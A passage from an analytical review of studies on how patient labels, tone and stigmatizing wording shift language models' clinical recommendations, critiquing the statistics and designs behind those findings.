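| Psychological stress affecting the pain | 49% | 84% (Black and homeless) | 39% (White) |
| Expected compliance with treatment, 1 to 10 | 7.39 | 8.03 (high income) | 4.66 (homeless) |
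| Combined risk score | 2.84 | 4.27 (homeless) | 2.52 (high income) |

The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.73 for opioid recommendations in Black homeless patients. But the percentages in the table differ by only 3.3 points, or about one extra opioid recommendation for every 30 patients, which gives an odds ratio of 1.15. The 1.73 comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same case. Such a model produces larger ratios when most cases get the same answer whatever the label, because the effect is then concentrated in the borderline cases. The odds ratio for having cancer rises in the same way, from 6.4 using the percentages to about 111 in the statistical model.

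Housing accounts for most of this effect. The odds ratio was 1.64 for homeless patients whose race was not stated, 1.61 for White homeless patients and 1.73 for Black homeless patients, so adding "Black" to "homeless" made little difference.

Low-income patients got slightly fewer opioids than unlabelled ones. Omar and colleagues suggest that models associate low income with a high risk of misuse and therefore withhold the drugs. But middle-income patients got even fewer opioids, which is hard to explain this way.

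The largest change in the table may not be a bias. The models were asked whether psychological stress might be present, and being homeless is stressful, so the label is essential to that question. The increase in the risk score for homeless patients is harder to justify. The score averages the risk of addiction, the risk of drug-seeking and the expected failure to follow treatment, and nearly two thirds of the increase came from expected failure to follow treatment. Living on the street does make it harder to store and take medicines, but the models predicted this failure although the case gave no sign of such trouble.

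The models rated pain almost identically in every group, and the researchers take this to mean that the models did not perceive it differently. However, each case stated the patient's own pain rating. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that four models copied such a rating in 61 to 100% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed the ratings from their cases because copied ratings can't show whether a model is biased.

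### Mental health referrals in opposite directions

Two later studies of the same design had conflicting results on mental health. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases from a digestive disease clinic and collected 136,000 answers. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for Black homeless patients (odds ratio 1.63), low-income patients (1.49) and Black transgender women (1.50) than for unlabelled patients. The emergency study found differences in the same direction.

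*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. The researchers gave twelve models 100 dizziness cases, each in 34 versions, and asked five yes-or-no questions about each version. They repeated everything ten times, collecting 2.04 million answers. Mental health referrals fell by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women, 9.1 for Black homeless patients and 7.7 for homeless patients of unstated race. The models were 4 points more likely to recommend a brain scan for low-income patients, which was also the reverse of the earlier result.

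Differences between research groups are unlikely to explain the conflict, because Omar and Eyal Klang worked on all four studies. The complaint may matter, because doctors often consider anxiety when dizziness is unexplained. Models may therefore refer many dizzy patients even without a label, which leaves more room for a label to lower the referral rate than to raise it. A label might also make a model give more weight to a physical cause, such as a stroke in someone who rarely sees a doctor. The extra brain scans for low-income patients fit that idea.

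The mix of models could also explain it. If some models refer homeless patients more often and others less often, the average depends on which models the researchers choose. Levartovsky and colleagues say they did not examine differences between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found different degrees of bias among three Chinese models on the same task. Running the same models on both the stomach cases and the dizziness cases would show whether the complaint or the choice of models matters more.

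It isn't clear whether too many or too few mental health referrals would do more harm. A needless referral can lead doctors to dismiss a physical illness as stress, but a missed one can leave a depressed patient without help. Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness than the general population, so a somewhat higher referral rate for them could be justified.

Tessler and colleagues found the largest gaps in cases where the diagnosis was unclear, and smaller ones when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Similarly, a patient's schizophrenia significantly affected the Japanese residents' decisions only when the case gave a symptom without a diagnosis. But the gap can shrink even if the model gives the label the same weight. Suppose a label always multiplies the odds of referral by 0.6. If the rest of the case leaves the chance of referral at 50%, the label lowers it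 to 37.5%, a drop of 12.5 points. If a clear ear problem has already brought the chance down to 5%, the same label lowers it to about 3%, a drop of about 2 points.

### Night shifts, jail and ambulances

A case can suggest a patient's social position without naming it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such cues on GPT-4o mini, using 220 real emergency visits. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a steady office job and irregular night shifts. The model rated each visit's urgency on the five-level scale that most American emergency departments use, once without the cue and once with each version.

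The two versions led to significantly different ratings for about three quarters of the cues. Zhang concludes that the model has hidden biases, but several of the unfavourable versions contain information that a triage nurse ought to consider.

| Cue | Unfavourable version | What it may tell a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Irregular night shifts in manual labour, with frequent fatigue | Fatigue is a symptom |
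| Insurance | Uninsured, and delays care because of the cost | The illness may be more advanced |
| Transport | Came by ambulance after delays in finding transport | More time has passed since the symptoms began |
| Recent hospital stay | Discharged within the past two weeks | This may be a complication |
| Living situation | Alone in an assisted facility | The patient may be frail |
| Home safety | Afraid of a partner after recent conflict | There may be hidden injuries, and home may be unsafe |
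| Justice system | Recently out of jail and struggling to readjust | Little about urgency |

Zhang checked the sentences by hand and removed clinical information from some of them, but these remained. A fairer test would separate the parts, for example by comparing "works night shifts" with "works night shifts and is often tired". If only the second phrase changed the rating, the model would be responding to a symptom.

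Some cues moved the rating in the same direction in both versions. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model reacts to words without understanding them. Adding any sentence could also have moved the rating, which the study could have tested by adding a neutral sentence of the same length.

Even a medically relevant cue can disadvantage a group. In the records Zhang used, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same urgency rating. A model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity would therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent. This could plausibly bias a model, though nurses assigned the urgency ratings, which may not have been equally accurate for both groups.

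Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They say that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change a child's urgency unless they affect the child's condition or the available history, and that not every shift means the same thing. But they also told the models to ignore previous hospital stays, and one of the phrases they added was a stay within the past 30 days for a related complaint, which a nurse could reasonably take into account.

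Names are another indirect cue, but the effect of one name can look like the effect of a group. Young and Matthews used two names for each group. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate pain slightly lower in White men than in every other group. Almost all of the difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker, which had the lowest average rating of the 16 names. The other White man, Todd Walsh, got ratings much like everyone else's. The researchers might have reported a bias against White men if Greg Baker had been the only White man's name they used.

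How a message hints at the user's background can affect a model's answers far more than random variation does. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), which varied these hints, GPT-5.2's rate of "yes" answers to health questions ranged from 72% to 92% across eight conditions, while repeated runs of the same condition typically differed by about one point. Two studies that present the same group in different ways can therefore reach different conclusions even if neither made a mistake.

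### Flip rate, direction and random variation

A flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes when researchers add, remove or reword one detail. It is hard to interpret because a model may change its answer even when the case is unchanged. Suppose a model triages 1,000 cases. When researchers run the same text again, 40 decisions change. When they add the label "homeless", 70 change, of which 55 become less urgent and 15 more urgent.

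| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate with the label | 70 ÷ 1,000 | 7% |
| Flip rate on a plain rerun | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Excess over the rerun | 7% − 4% | 3 points |
| Net shift towards less urgent | (55 − 15) ÷ 1,000 | 4 points |

Adding the label changed 7% of decisions, but rerunning the model without any edit changes 4%, so the label can't account for the full 7%. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the label has an effect. If the 70 changes were random, about 35 would go each way. Instead, 55 were towards less urgent care and 15 towards more urgent care. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about twice in a million tries, so the label is making the model treat patients as less urgent.

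A label that pushes decisions down also prevents some of the upward changes that would otherwise have happened, so subtracting the random changes doesn't isolate the label's effect. If the 40 random changes were 20 in each direction, subtracting them would leave 35 downward changes and minus 5 upward ones. The net shift can therefore be larger than the excess flip rate.

A flip rate can miss a bias because it ignores the direction of the changes. If the label changed only 40 decisions, the same number as a rerun, but 38 of them became less urgent, the excess would be zero despite a clear bias. If 70 decisions changed, half becoming more urgent and half less, the label might be helping some patients and harming others, or just making the model less consistent.

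The direction of a shift doesn't show which answer is right. Aljohani and colleagues count shifts towards under-triage and over-triage separately, but they measure both from the model's first answer. If that answer was too urgent, a shift "towards under-triage" could be a correction.

The rate at which models change their answers on an identical rerun varies enough to change a study's conclusion. Young and Matthews cite an experiment on six models in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of identical runs gave different decisions, depending on the model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), six models changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers to exam questions (20.3%) when the researchers added a race and a sex to the question. This raw flip rate includes any changes that a rerun alone would have caused. The added words could also change the patient's age, because the software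 used 45 whenever a question didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn.

### Why tiny differences become significant

Statistical significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 50% of unlabelled patients and 50.5% of low-income ones. For independent answers, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about

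√(0.5 ÷ number of answers in each group)

With 1,000 answers in each group, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a half-point difference could easily be due to chance. With a million answers in each group, the standard error is 0.07 points, and the same difference is seven standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. The label then probably has an effect, but it changes the decision for only 1 patient in 200.

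*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, reports several small but statistically significant differences. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.043 points better than men's on a scale from 1 to 5 (p < 0.001). No dentist would notice this difference in a single patient, but small differences can add up if a health system applies them to millions of people.

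A large number of answers can also come from few cases. The 2.04 million answers about dizziness cover only 100 invented patients, because the questions were repeated for the same patients, much as ChatGPT was run 50 times on each of the residents' cases.

### When the patient's sex should not matter

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, 2026) wrote 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. Four models listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each vignette. The researchers ran each version ten times and combined the ten lists into one. At a medium randomness setting, 58% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model, had at least one diagnosis that appeared for only one sex.

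These figures almost certainly exaggerate the effect of sex, because two lists for the same man could also differ. The paper's results suggest that randomness plays a large part. When the researchers raised the randomness setting from 0.2 to 1.0 and kept the sex labels the same, the overlap between GPT-4o mini's lists for men and women fell from 0.76 to 0.50, or from roughly 4.3 to 3.3 shared diagnoses out of five. Comparing two sets of ten runs for the same sex would show how much of the mismatch is noise.

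Some differences may also be legitimate. Many diseases are a little more common in one sex, so the fifth most likely diagnosis can differ between a man and a woman even when both need the same first test. A change in the top diagnosis would be more worrying.

The same models also had to guess the patient's sex from vignettes that didn't state it. All four always guessed male for cardiology and urology, and female for psychiatry and rheumatology. The 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so each of these results rests on only one or two cases. When allowed to decline, GPT-4o mini always did, and the other three did in 58 to 84% of cases.

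### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Concern about racial bias in these models grew after a 2024 paper in which Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent typical patients with various diseases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described were Black. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, but not nearly common enough to justify that figure.

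Newer models have not clearly improved at this task. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 significantly misrepresented the racial mix of patients in 67% of 18 conditions, compared with 78% for o3-mini and 89% for DeepSeek-R1. However, a model that describes a stereotypical patient when asked for an example can still give the right diagnosis when a patient doesn't fit the stereotype.

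Tests of newer models' judgement mostly show small or inconsistent effects of race. In the most careful one, run in November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, on 50 cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name, and compared each group with White men. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

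Changing the patient's identity changed the models' answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same text, typically by half a percentage point. With a less strict correction, applied within each model and setting, six differences remained. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids than a White man. This is the opposite of the pattern among doctors, who tend to undertreat pain in Black patients.

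The results for opioids are less conclusive than those for pain ratings, and they are compatible with the earlier opioid study. Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of five points or more in opioid offers in only 170 of 238 comparisons, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the 3.3 points in the earlier study. They also didn't test housing or income, and housing had the largest effect on opioids in that study.

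Other recent tests are slightly less reassuring. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases with known diagnoses, so it could measure accuracy directly. With simple instructions, the models showed ten significant differences linked to race or sex. The paper describes Black patients as disproportionately affected because they accounted for four of the ten instances in which a racial group had significantly lower accuracy. An even spread across the four racial groups would give each two or three, and a given group would reach four or more by chance about 22% of the time.

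The test of ChatGPT Health found no detectable effect of race, gender or barriers to care on triage. But the results were too imprecise to rule out differences large enough to matter (TechBriefly, 2026). A larger test on real emergency records also found no consistent harm from race labels.

In Young and Matthews's experiment, recommendations depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For the same White man with the same pain, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

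## Do tone and judgemental wording change a model's recommendations?

Tone and judgemental wording can both change a language model's recommendations. Informal or emotional messages make the advice less consistent but don't always lead to less care, while notes with wording that expresses doubt about the patient or blames them usually lead to less care. Several experiments changed facts along with the wording, so it is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the wording itself. The best evidence of harm comes from real emergency records, where calling someone a frequent visitor sometimes made a model prioritise the less sick of two patients.

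### Typos, capital letters and dramatic language

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether models react to the way patients write. They used 61 invented cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They added typos or extra spaces, put everything in capitals or lower case, or replaced full stops with exclamation marks. They also had a small language model rewrite the text in a colourful or uncertain style, so "I've developed a rash" became "Oh god, I've developed a rash" or "I think I've developed a rash". In other versions, they swapped or removed the patient's gender.

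GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered every version of the messages. The researchers extracted three recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource. They also reran the unedited messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edits, which many studies of social labels did not do.

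The table shows how often the advice about managing at home changed, in percentage points above a plain rerun. The last column is the first minus the second, which is a valid subtraction because the paper defines both as shares of all cases.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
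| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The paper reports that the edits changed advice towards self-management by about 4.6 points on average, with wrongful changes in that direction at about 4.1 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9% increase in advice to self-manage, but that is roughly how often the advice changed in either direction.

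Even 4.6 points overstates the net increase, because recommendations for other patients changed in the opposite direction. In the table, the changes in the two directions average 3.8 and 3.9 points, so they almost cancel out. The paper's averages, which don't quite match the table's rows, imply 4.6 and 2.8. The share of patients told to manage at home therefore rose by between about 0 and 2 points. Typos and uncertain language seem to have reduced that share.

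The advice on seeing a clinician is better evidence that the edits reduced care. Compared with a rerun, the share of cases that changed from a visit to no visit was about 3.8 points higher, and the share that changed from no visit to a visit was about 1 point lower. Recommended visits therefore fell by nearly 5 points.

The researchers also tested seven of the edits on 1,333 exam-style cases, both as plain text and as conversations with a simulated patient. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points with plain text and between 6.9 and 7.6 points in the conversational formats, although MIT News reports that the problem was worse in conversation. Oddly, the drop hardly depended on the edit. With plain text, putting everything in lower case reduced accuracy by 7.7 points, the same as swapping the patient's gender. A common cause, such as a difference in how the researchers processed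 the original and edited cases, might explain part of the drop.

### Worse advice for women

The edits led to more mistakes about women than about men. Extra spaces, for example, produced about 7% more errors for women. Most edits also made the models more likely to stop recommending a visit for women than for men, including for women who needed one. The advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but the models wrongly told more women to manage at home.

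However, the men and women in these messages were different people with different complaints. The edits may have harmed recommendations most for a type of complaint that was more common among the women. Gourabathina and colleagues could have checked this by adding the same typos to each original message and its gender-swapped copy.

The researchers found similar gaps when they removed every sign of gender and grouped the patients by the gender each model guessed. The models may have been reacting to an impression that the writer was a woman. But they may have guessed the gender from the complaint, in which case the complaint could again explain the gaps.

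Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, avoided this problem by giving three newer models identical symptoms for men and women: a persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of young men but 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap disappeared at age 65.

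The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause. The condition is more common in women of childbearing age, so the patient's sex is essential to the diagnosis. But her sex is a poor reason to lower the urgency, because the condition can permanently damage sight and a young woman with these symptoms could have a brain tumour instead. Wong used only one set of symptoms, running each version 30 times, so the gap could be much smaller for other complaints.

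### Doctors and models on the same messages

A patient's tone might sway doctors too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten physicians and five models the same three questions about original and edited cases. Three physicians read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer from the three who read the original counted as the correct answer for every version.

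GPT-4o made the edits, which were milder than before. In one colourful version, a woman's arms "really sometimes hurt" when she sneezes. The table gives the average accuracy over the three questions for the physicians and four of the models. The last column covers only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions.

| Reader | Original | Gender swapped | Colourful | Uncertain | Change where the verdict held |
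|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 88.2% | 83.6% | 86.1% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 81.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.8% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 81.0% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | 80.3% | 70.9% | 71.9% | −13.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.1% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% | −1.3 |

The fifth model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, lost more than 12 points with every kind of edit.

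Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on both studies, told MIT News that some changes easily disrupt models but not human clinicians. The table only partly supports this, because the physicians' accuracy was also almost 7 points lower on colourful messages than on the originals, a slightly smaller drop than Llama's.

Part of the drop in the physicians' score probably wasn't caused by the tone edits. The edits cover only two of the four sets of cases, and those two may be harder than the others. The physicians' score on the original cases is also too high, because their own readings of those cases determined the correct answers. A new group of physicians reading the unedited text would probably have scored lower too.

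Comparing readers within a column is therefore safer. GPT-4o was about a point better than the physicians on the originals and almost 4 points worse on the colourful messages. Qwen was nearly level with the physicians on the originals and almost 13 points worse on the colourful messages. Llama was within about a point of the physicians on the colourful messages but 5 points worse on the uncertain ones.

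In the last column, some models changed their advice when most physicians saw no reason to. This isn't evidence that physicians are more consistent than the models, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' verdict didn't change.

In this study, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse, whereas in the 2025 study the edits reduced the number of recommended visits. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one extracted recommendations from free-text answers while the later one asked for a yes or no. Tone therefore doesn't seem to shift models' recommendations consistently towards more or less care.

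Tone can also carry clinical information. A patient who says "I think I had a seizure" sounds less certain than one who says "I had a seizure", and a doctor might reasonably ask them different questions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier comparison of clinicians and models, warns that such changes in wording can accidentally hide or play down clinical information.

### Notes that doubt, blame or disparage the patient

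Medical notes contain the writer's judgement of the patient as well as the patient's own words. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and suspected fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. They replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing versions. Of these 21 replacements, seven cast doubt on the patient, seven blamed him and seven disparaged him.

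The sickle cell note closely resembles the one Goddu and colleagues gave to residents, and both mention the patient's girlfriend lying on the bed with her shoes on. It expresses doubt (the patient "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10), blame (he "no-showed" for an appointment) and disparagement (he is "narcotic dependent").

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose between four treatment options. They read 15 wordings of each note, and each wording came in 128 versions with different names, ages and other personal characteristics, for a total of 69,120 decisions. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' written reasoning, which probably made the effect larger, since more reasoning reduced it in a later test.

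All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes. Even one altered passage produced a significant shift, and more altered passages increased it. Wording that expressed doubt reduced treatment intensity the most. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions most, and GLM-5 changed them least. Some models were fairly stable on particular conditions.

The effect was strongest for fibromyalgia, which no blood test or scan can confirm. Huang and colleagues suggest that once the note cast doubt on the patient's account, the models had little other evidence to rely on.

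With 4,608 answers for each wording, even a shift of a few points would be statistically significant. The answers also come from only four notes, so it is unclear how well the results apply to other patients.

### Is more treatment better?

Huang and colleagues gave the least intensive option 0 points, two intermediate options 50 each and the most intensive option 100.

| Patient | Option worth 0 | Option worth 100 |
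|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan and referral to a surgeon |
| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress the importance of following treatment | Hospital treatment for the fluid and evaluation for a liver transplant |
| Suspected fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Pregabalin and forms for changes at work |

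The most intensive option isn't always the best one. The man with sickle cell disease takes 200 mg of slow-release oxycodone a day, so he may well need a large dose of hydromorphone. But in the second part of the note he is asleep and isn't wearing his oxygen mask, both reasons for caution with any opioid. For the knee, many doctors would start with an X-ray, which isn't among the options, before ordering a scan and involving a surgeon.

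The scoring is much easier to defend for cirrhosis. The patient's bilirubin, creatinine and clotting results give him about 16 points on MELD, a standard measure of how severe liver disease is. Doctors usually consider a transplant evaluation from about 15, and he reports drinking no alcohol for 18 months. A model that stops recommending the evaluation because the note is worded "claims to be abstinent" may keep him from getting a new liver.

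A lower score therefore means less treatment, which is only sometimes worse. But if the two notes describe the same facts, a model that makes different recommendations for them is still inconsistent.

### Twenty-one passages against one word

Huang and colleagues also report that wording affected the models far more than the patient's race, sex, age or name did. They conclude that the main source of unfair treatment by models is shifting from identity to language.

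The comparison is uneven because changing the patient's race alters only a word or two, while 21 stigmatizing passages change the note substantially. The effect sizes include all the outputs, even those for the most heavily altered notes. A fairer test would compare one stigmatizing phrase with one social label. The conclusion could still be right, since Young and Matthews found that race and sex made almost no difference to newer models' treatment of pain.

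The result for a single passage is also more relevant to practice, because few real notes are likely to contain 21 such passages. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes across several common types. An earlier search for well-documented phrases found it in only 1 in 40 admission notes, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as stigmatizing.

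### What the attitude scores measure

The models also filled in a ten-item questionnaire designed for clinicians. It asks how much the reader likes and respects the patient, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. Stigmatizing notes lowered the scores that all nine models gave to all four patients. Blame had the largest effect. Gemini's scores fell most and Claude's least.

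Some of this decline may be ordinary reading comprehension. A reader who learns that a patient missed his appointments and stopped his medication has reason to expect him to ignore advice again, so a lower answer about whether he will follow advice may accurately reflect the note. It is harder to justify a lower answer about respect, though it is also unclear what it means for a model to respect someone.

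Questionnaire answers are model output and don't show what goes on inside the model, although Huang and colleagues argue that the scores reveal a damaged internal picture of the patient even when the treatment is fair. The scores also didn't track treatment closely, falling most for the patient with sickle cell disease, whose treatment changed least. Low scores are therefore a poor guide to which patients will get less care, though they might matter if a model writes messages to patients or summarizes their records for other staff.

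### Checking the choice against what happened next

Philip Jarrett and colleagues asked three open models which of two real emergency patients should be seen first. The records came from two academic hospitals, Stanford in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). The patients in each pair had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked that patient at rates well above chance.

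The researchers then added a detail, such as a psychiatric history or the number of recent visits. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Labelling the sicker patient a frequent visitor shifted the choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Each figure is the highest for any model and hospital, not an average. The frequent-visitor label did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

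This is a stronger test than checking whether a model gives the same answer to two versions of a case, because the outcomes are known. Suppose a model picks the sicker patient in 650 of 1,000 pairs. After researchers add a label, 120 choices change, 90 of them away from the sicker patient and 30 towards. The flip rate is 12%, which doesn't show whether the new choices are better or worse. Using the outcomes, researchers can see that correct choices fell from 650 to 590.

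Outcomes also guard against a model that is consistently wrong. One that always preferred the healthier patient would have a flip rate of zero.

But this test can't show whether being a frequent visitor is informative, because the researchers added the label themselves. Suppose real frequent visitors deteriorate half as often as other patients who seem equally ill on arrival. Giving them somewhat lower priority would then be right more often than wrong, but it would still look harmful in this experiment, because the researchers attached the label to patients who did deteriorate. To find the label's likelihood ratio, researchers would have to compare real frequent visitors with other patients of the same apparent urgency.

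Treatment also affects the outcomes, since a patient may have stayed stable because a doctor acted quickly. The models compared two patients at a time, whereas a triage nurse has to rank a whole waiting room.

The test does show what happens when a patient with the label is seriously ill, which staff know from experience. In *Experiences providing care to patients with mental health conditions*, a nurse at a Jerusalem emergency department compares psychiatric patients who come often to the boy who cried wolf. The nurse says staff push them aside, and then someone discovers that this time they really are sick.

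### Separating the words from the facts

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions. According to Alexander, the stigmatizing version did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the two examples that UT Southwestern quotes differ in more than wording.

In the first, "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" became "17 visits in the past 12 months". The visit count contains no judgement, but it leaves out the chronic conditions, which are a reason to raise the priority. The gap between the two versions could come from that omission as much as from any stigma.

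In the second, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" became "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A person on maintenance therapy takes a prescribed drug such as methadone and may be stable. Someone who injected heroin today could be close to an overdose or have a serious infection of the blood or heart valves. A model should be able to treat these two patients differently.

Huang and colleagues say they changed only the subjective framing. The vital signs and laboratory results did stay the same, but other facts changed.

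| Neutral note | Stigmatizing note | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Has 8–10 pain crises a year | Is in the emergency department "frequently" | The number of crises is missing |
| Could not get his last hydroxyurea refill because travel had become difficult | Has been "poorly compliant" with hydroxyurea | The reason is missing |
| Is not tolerating the oxygen mask | Has been swearing at a nurse and refuses the mask | There is a new behaviour |
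| Knee movement is limited by discomfort | Made a "poor effort" when the doctor tested the knee | A physical finding is missing |
| Hopes pregabalin will let him exercise | Refuses to exercise unless he gets pregabalin or something similar | His attitude to exercise is different |

The lost information can matter because a limited range of movement is a reason to examine a knee more closely, whereas a test done with poor effort shows little. A model that recommends fewer scans after reading "poor effort" may be responding to the weaker finding rather than to the judgemental tone.

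A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to be abstinent may have evidence, such as the smell of alcohol, or may just dislike him. Unless the doctor gives a reason, a reader can't tell which, so the word deserves little weight. Wording that expressed doubt reduced treatment more than blame or disparagement did, so the models may have been relying too much on the previous doctor's opinion.

Separating wording from content takes four versions instead of two. For the heroin example, they could look like this:

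| | Respectful wording | Disparaging wording |
|---|---|---|
| In treatment | "Has opioid use disorder and takes methadone" | "Is a heroin addict and takes methadone" |
| Used today | "Has opioid use disorder and injected heroin today" | "Is a heroin addict and injected heroin today" |

Differences between the columns would come from the wording, and differences between the rows would come from the facts. Replacing "substance use disorder" with "substance abuser" is also almost purely a change of wording, and *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that "substance abuser" makes appropriate treatment less likely.

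Some results can be judged wrong despite the confounding. Heroin use on the same day should, if anything, make a patient more urgent than stable treatment does. If mentioning it leads a model to lower the priority of a patient who is about to deteriorate, the model is wrong whether it reacted to the fact or to the phrasing.

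## Which personal details does good care depend on?

Good care depends on personal details that point to the cause of an illness, limit which treatments can work, or show what the patient wants or that the patient is in danger. Doctors often overlook these details, and language models can mention them without changing their advice much. Cutting every vignette down to symptoms and test results would remove details that bias readers, but it would also lead them to recommend some plans that were bound to fail. Race and sex are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than a lost job is, because they change the probability of some diseases but not others.

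### What stripping a case removes

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to extract objective clinical facts from a patient's account and delete everything else, including being unable to afford something, delaying care because of the cost, and using home remedies. Deleting these details may be harmless when the question is a multiple-choice diagnosis. But a delay shows how long the patient has been ill, some herbal remedies damage the liver, and a patient who can't afford a drug won't take it.

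A contextual error is a care plan that is wrong for a patient because it ignores a relevant fact about the patient's life. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010) measured how often doctors make such errors. Eight actors posing as patients made 399 unannounced visits to 111 internal medicine physicians. They played versions of four cases, which could include a medical complication, a complication in the patient's life, or both. In the asthma case, the medical complication was acid reflux and the life complication was that the patient could not afford his inhaler, according to *Uncharted territory* (Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues).

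The physicians' plans were free of errors in 73% of the uncomplicated visits, 22% of the visits where circumstances in the patient's life complicated the case, and 9% of those where there was a medical complication as well. The study's design explains some of this drop, since a complicated case gives a doctor more to find. But the physicians also followed up fewer hints about the patient's life than about medical problems.

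In the asthma case described in Weiner (2016), *Listening for What Matters*, an actor plays a patient whose asthma has worsened since he lost his insurance and began skipping doses of an expensive brand-name inhaler. He doesn't volunteer this, but he remarks, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." One doctor said he was sorry, asked about allergies, prescribed a higher dose of the same drug and ordered lung function tests. Another asked whether the job loss was affecting his health care, learned that he couldn't afford the inhaler and prescribed a much cheaper generic version. The actor saw 50 physicians, and only about 30% of the visits ended with a plan that addressed the real problem.

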